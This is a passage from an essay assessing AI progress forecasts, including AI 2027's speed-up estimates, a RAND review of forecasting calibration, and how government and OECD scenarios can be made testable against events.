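Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up is 2-fold, that 20-fold is needed, and that the doubling time is 5 months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4-fold in April, and using that as the current value would give September 2027. Using 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower limit, would give spring 2030.

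The inputs therefore leave plenty of room for the methods to disagree, but the same person chose them for all three methods, which also feed into the same larger model. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if separate teams had set the inputs independently.

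In early 2026, a review from RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about the whole field. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters of advanced AI have too few resolved forecasts to establish how well calibrated they are, and that nobody has independently validated the most influential models. They recommend that outsiders challenge the main assumptions, test how much each one affects the results, and regularly compare predictions with outcomes. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The comparison of *AI 2027* with events does not meet RAND's standard, because its authors graded their own predictions and chose which ones to count.

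Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is useful evidence about direction, but the people behind all three follow the same AI releases and read many of the same forecasts. Revisions can also be large. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date at which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

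### When scenarios should be judged as predictions

The Government Office for Science says in both of its reports that its scenarios are meant to prepare people for the future, not predict it. This is a fair defence when a planner uses a scenario to test a policy, because the test can be useful even if the scenario never happens. It is better to judge a set of scenarios by whether it gave people time to prepare for something like what happened. The 2023 set did reasonably well, because its upper extreme included AI that acts without human input. It also correctly expected a few companies to stay at or near the frontier.

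The reply is less fair when a publication describes its range as plausible, because events can contradict that claim. The OECD's plausible range for 2030 includes AI levelling off at roughly its 2025 abilities, and the Government Office for Science describes its lowest and highest scores as bounds on plausible outcomes. The reply also doesn't help a government that relied on the lower limit. Rules written for AI that only responds to requests would have been out of date by 2026, whatever the scenario was intended to do.

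Authors can make scenarios easier to check by saying in advance which observation would rule one out. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. By February 2026, according to Cotra, AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. But the agents had unusually precise instructions, and the results were imperfect. Planners could reasonably disagree about whether this met RAND's trigger, so authors should specify the test, the success rate and the threshold. For the OECD's stalled trajectory, the trigger could have been a 50% time horizon above 7 hours on METR's revised tasks, with the whole 95% interval also above 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 would have met the first condition but not the second.
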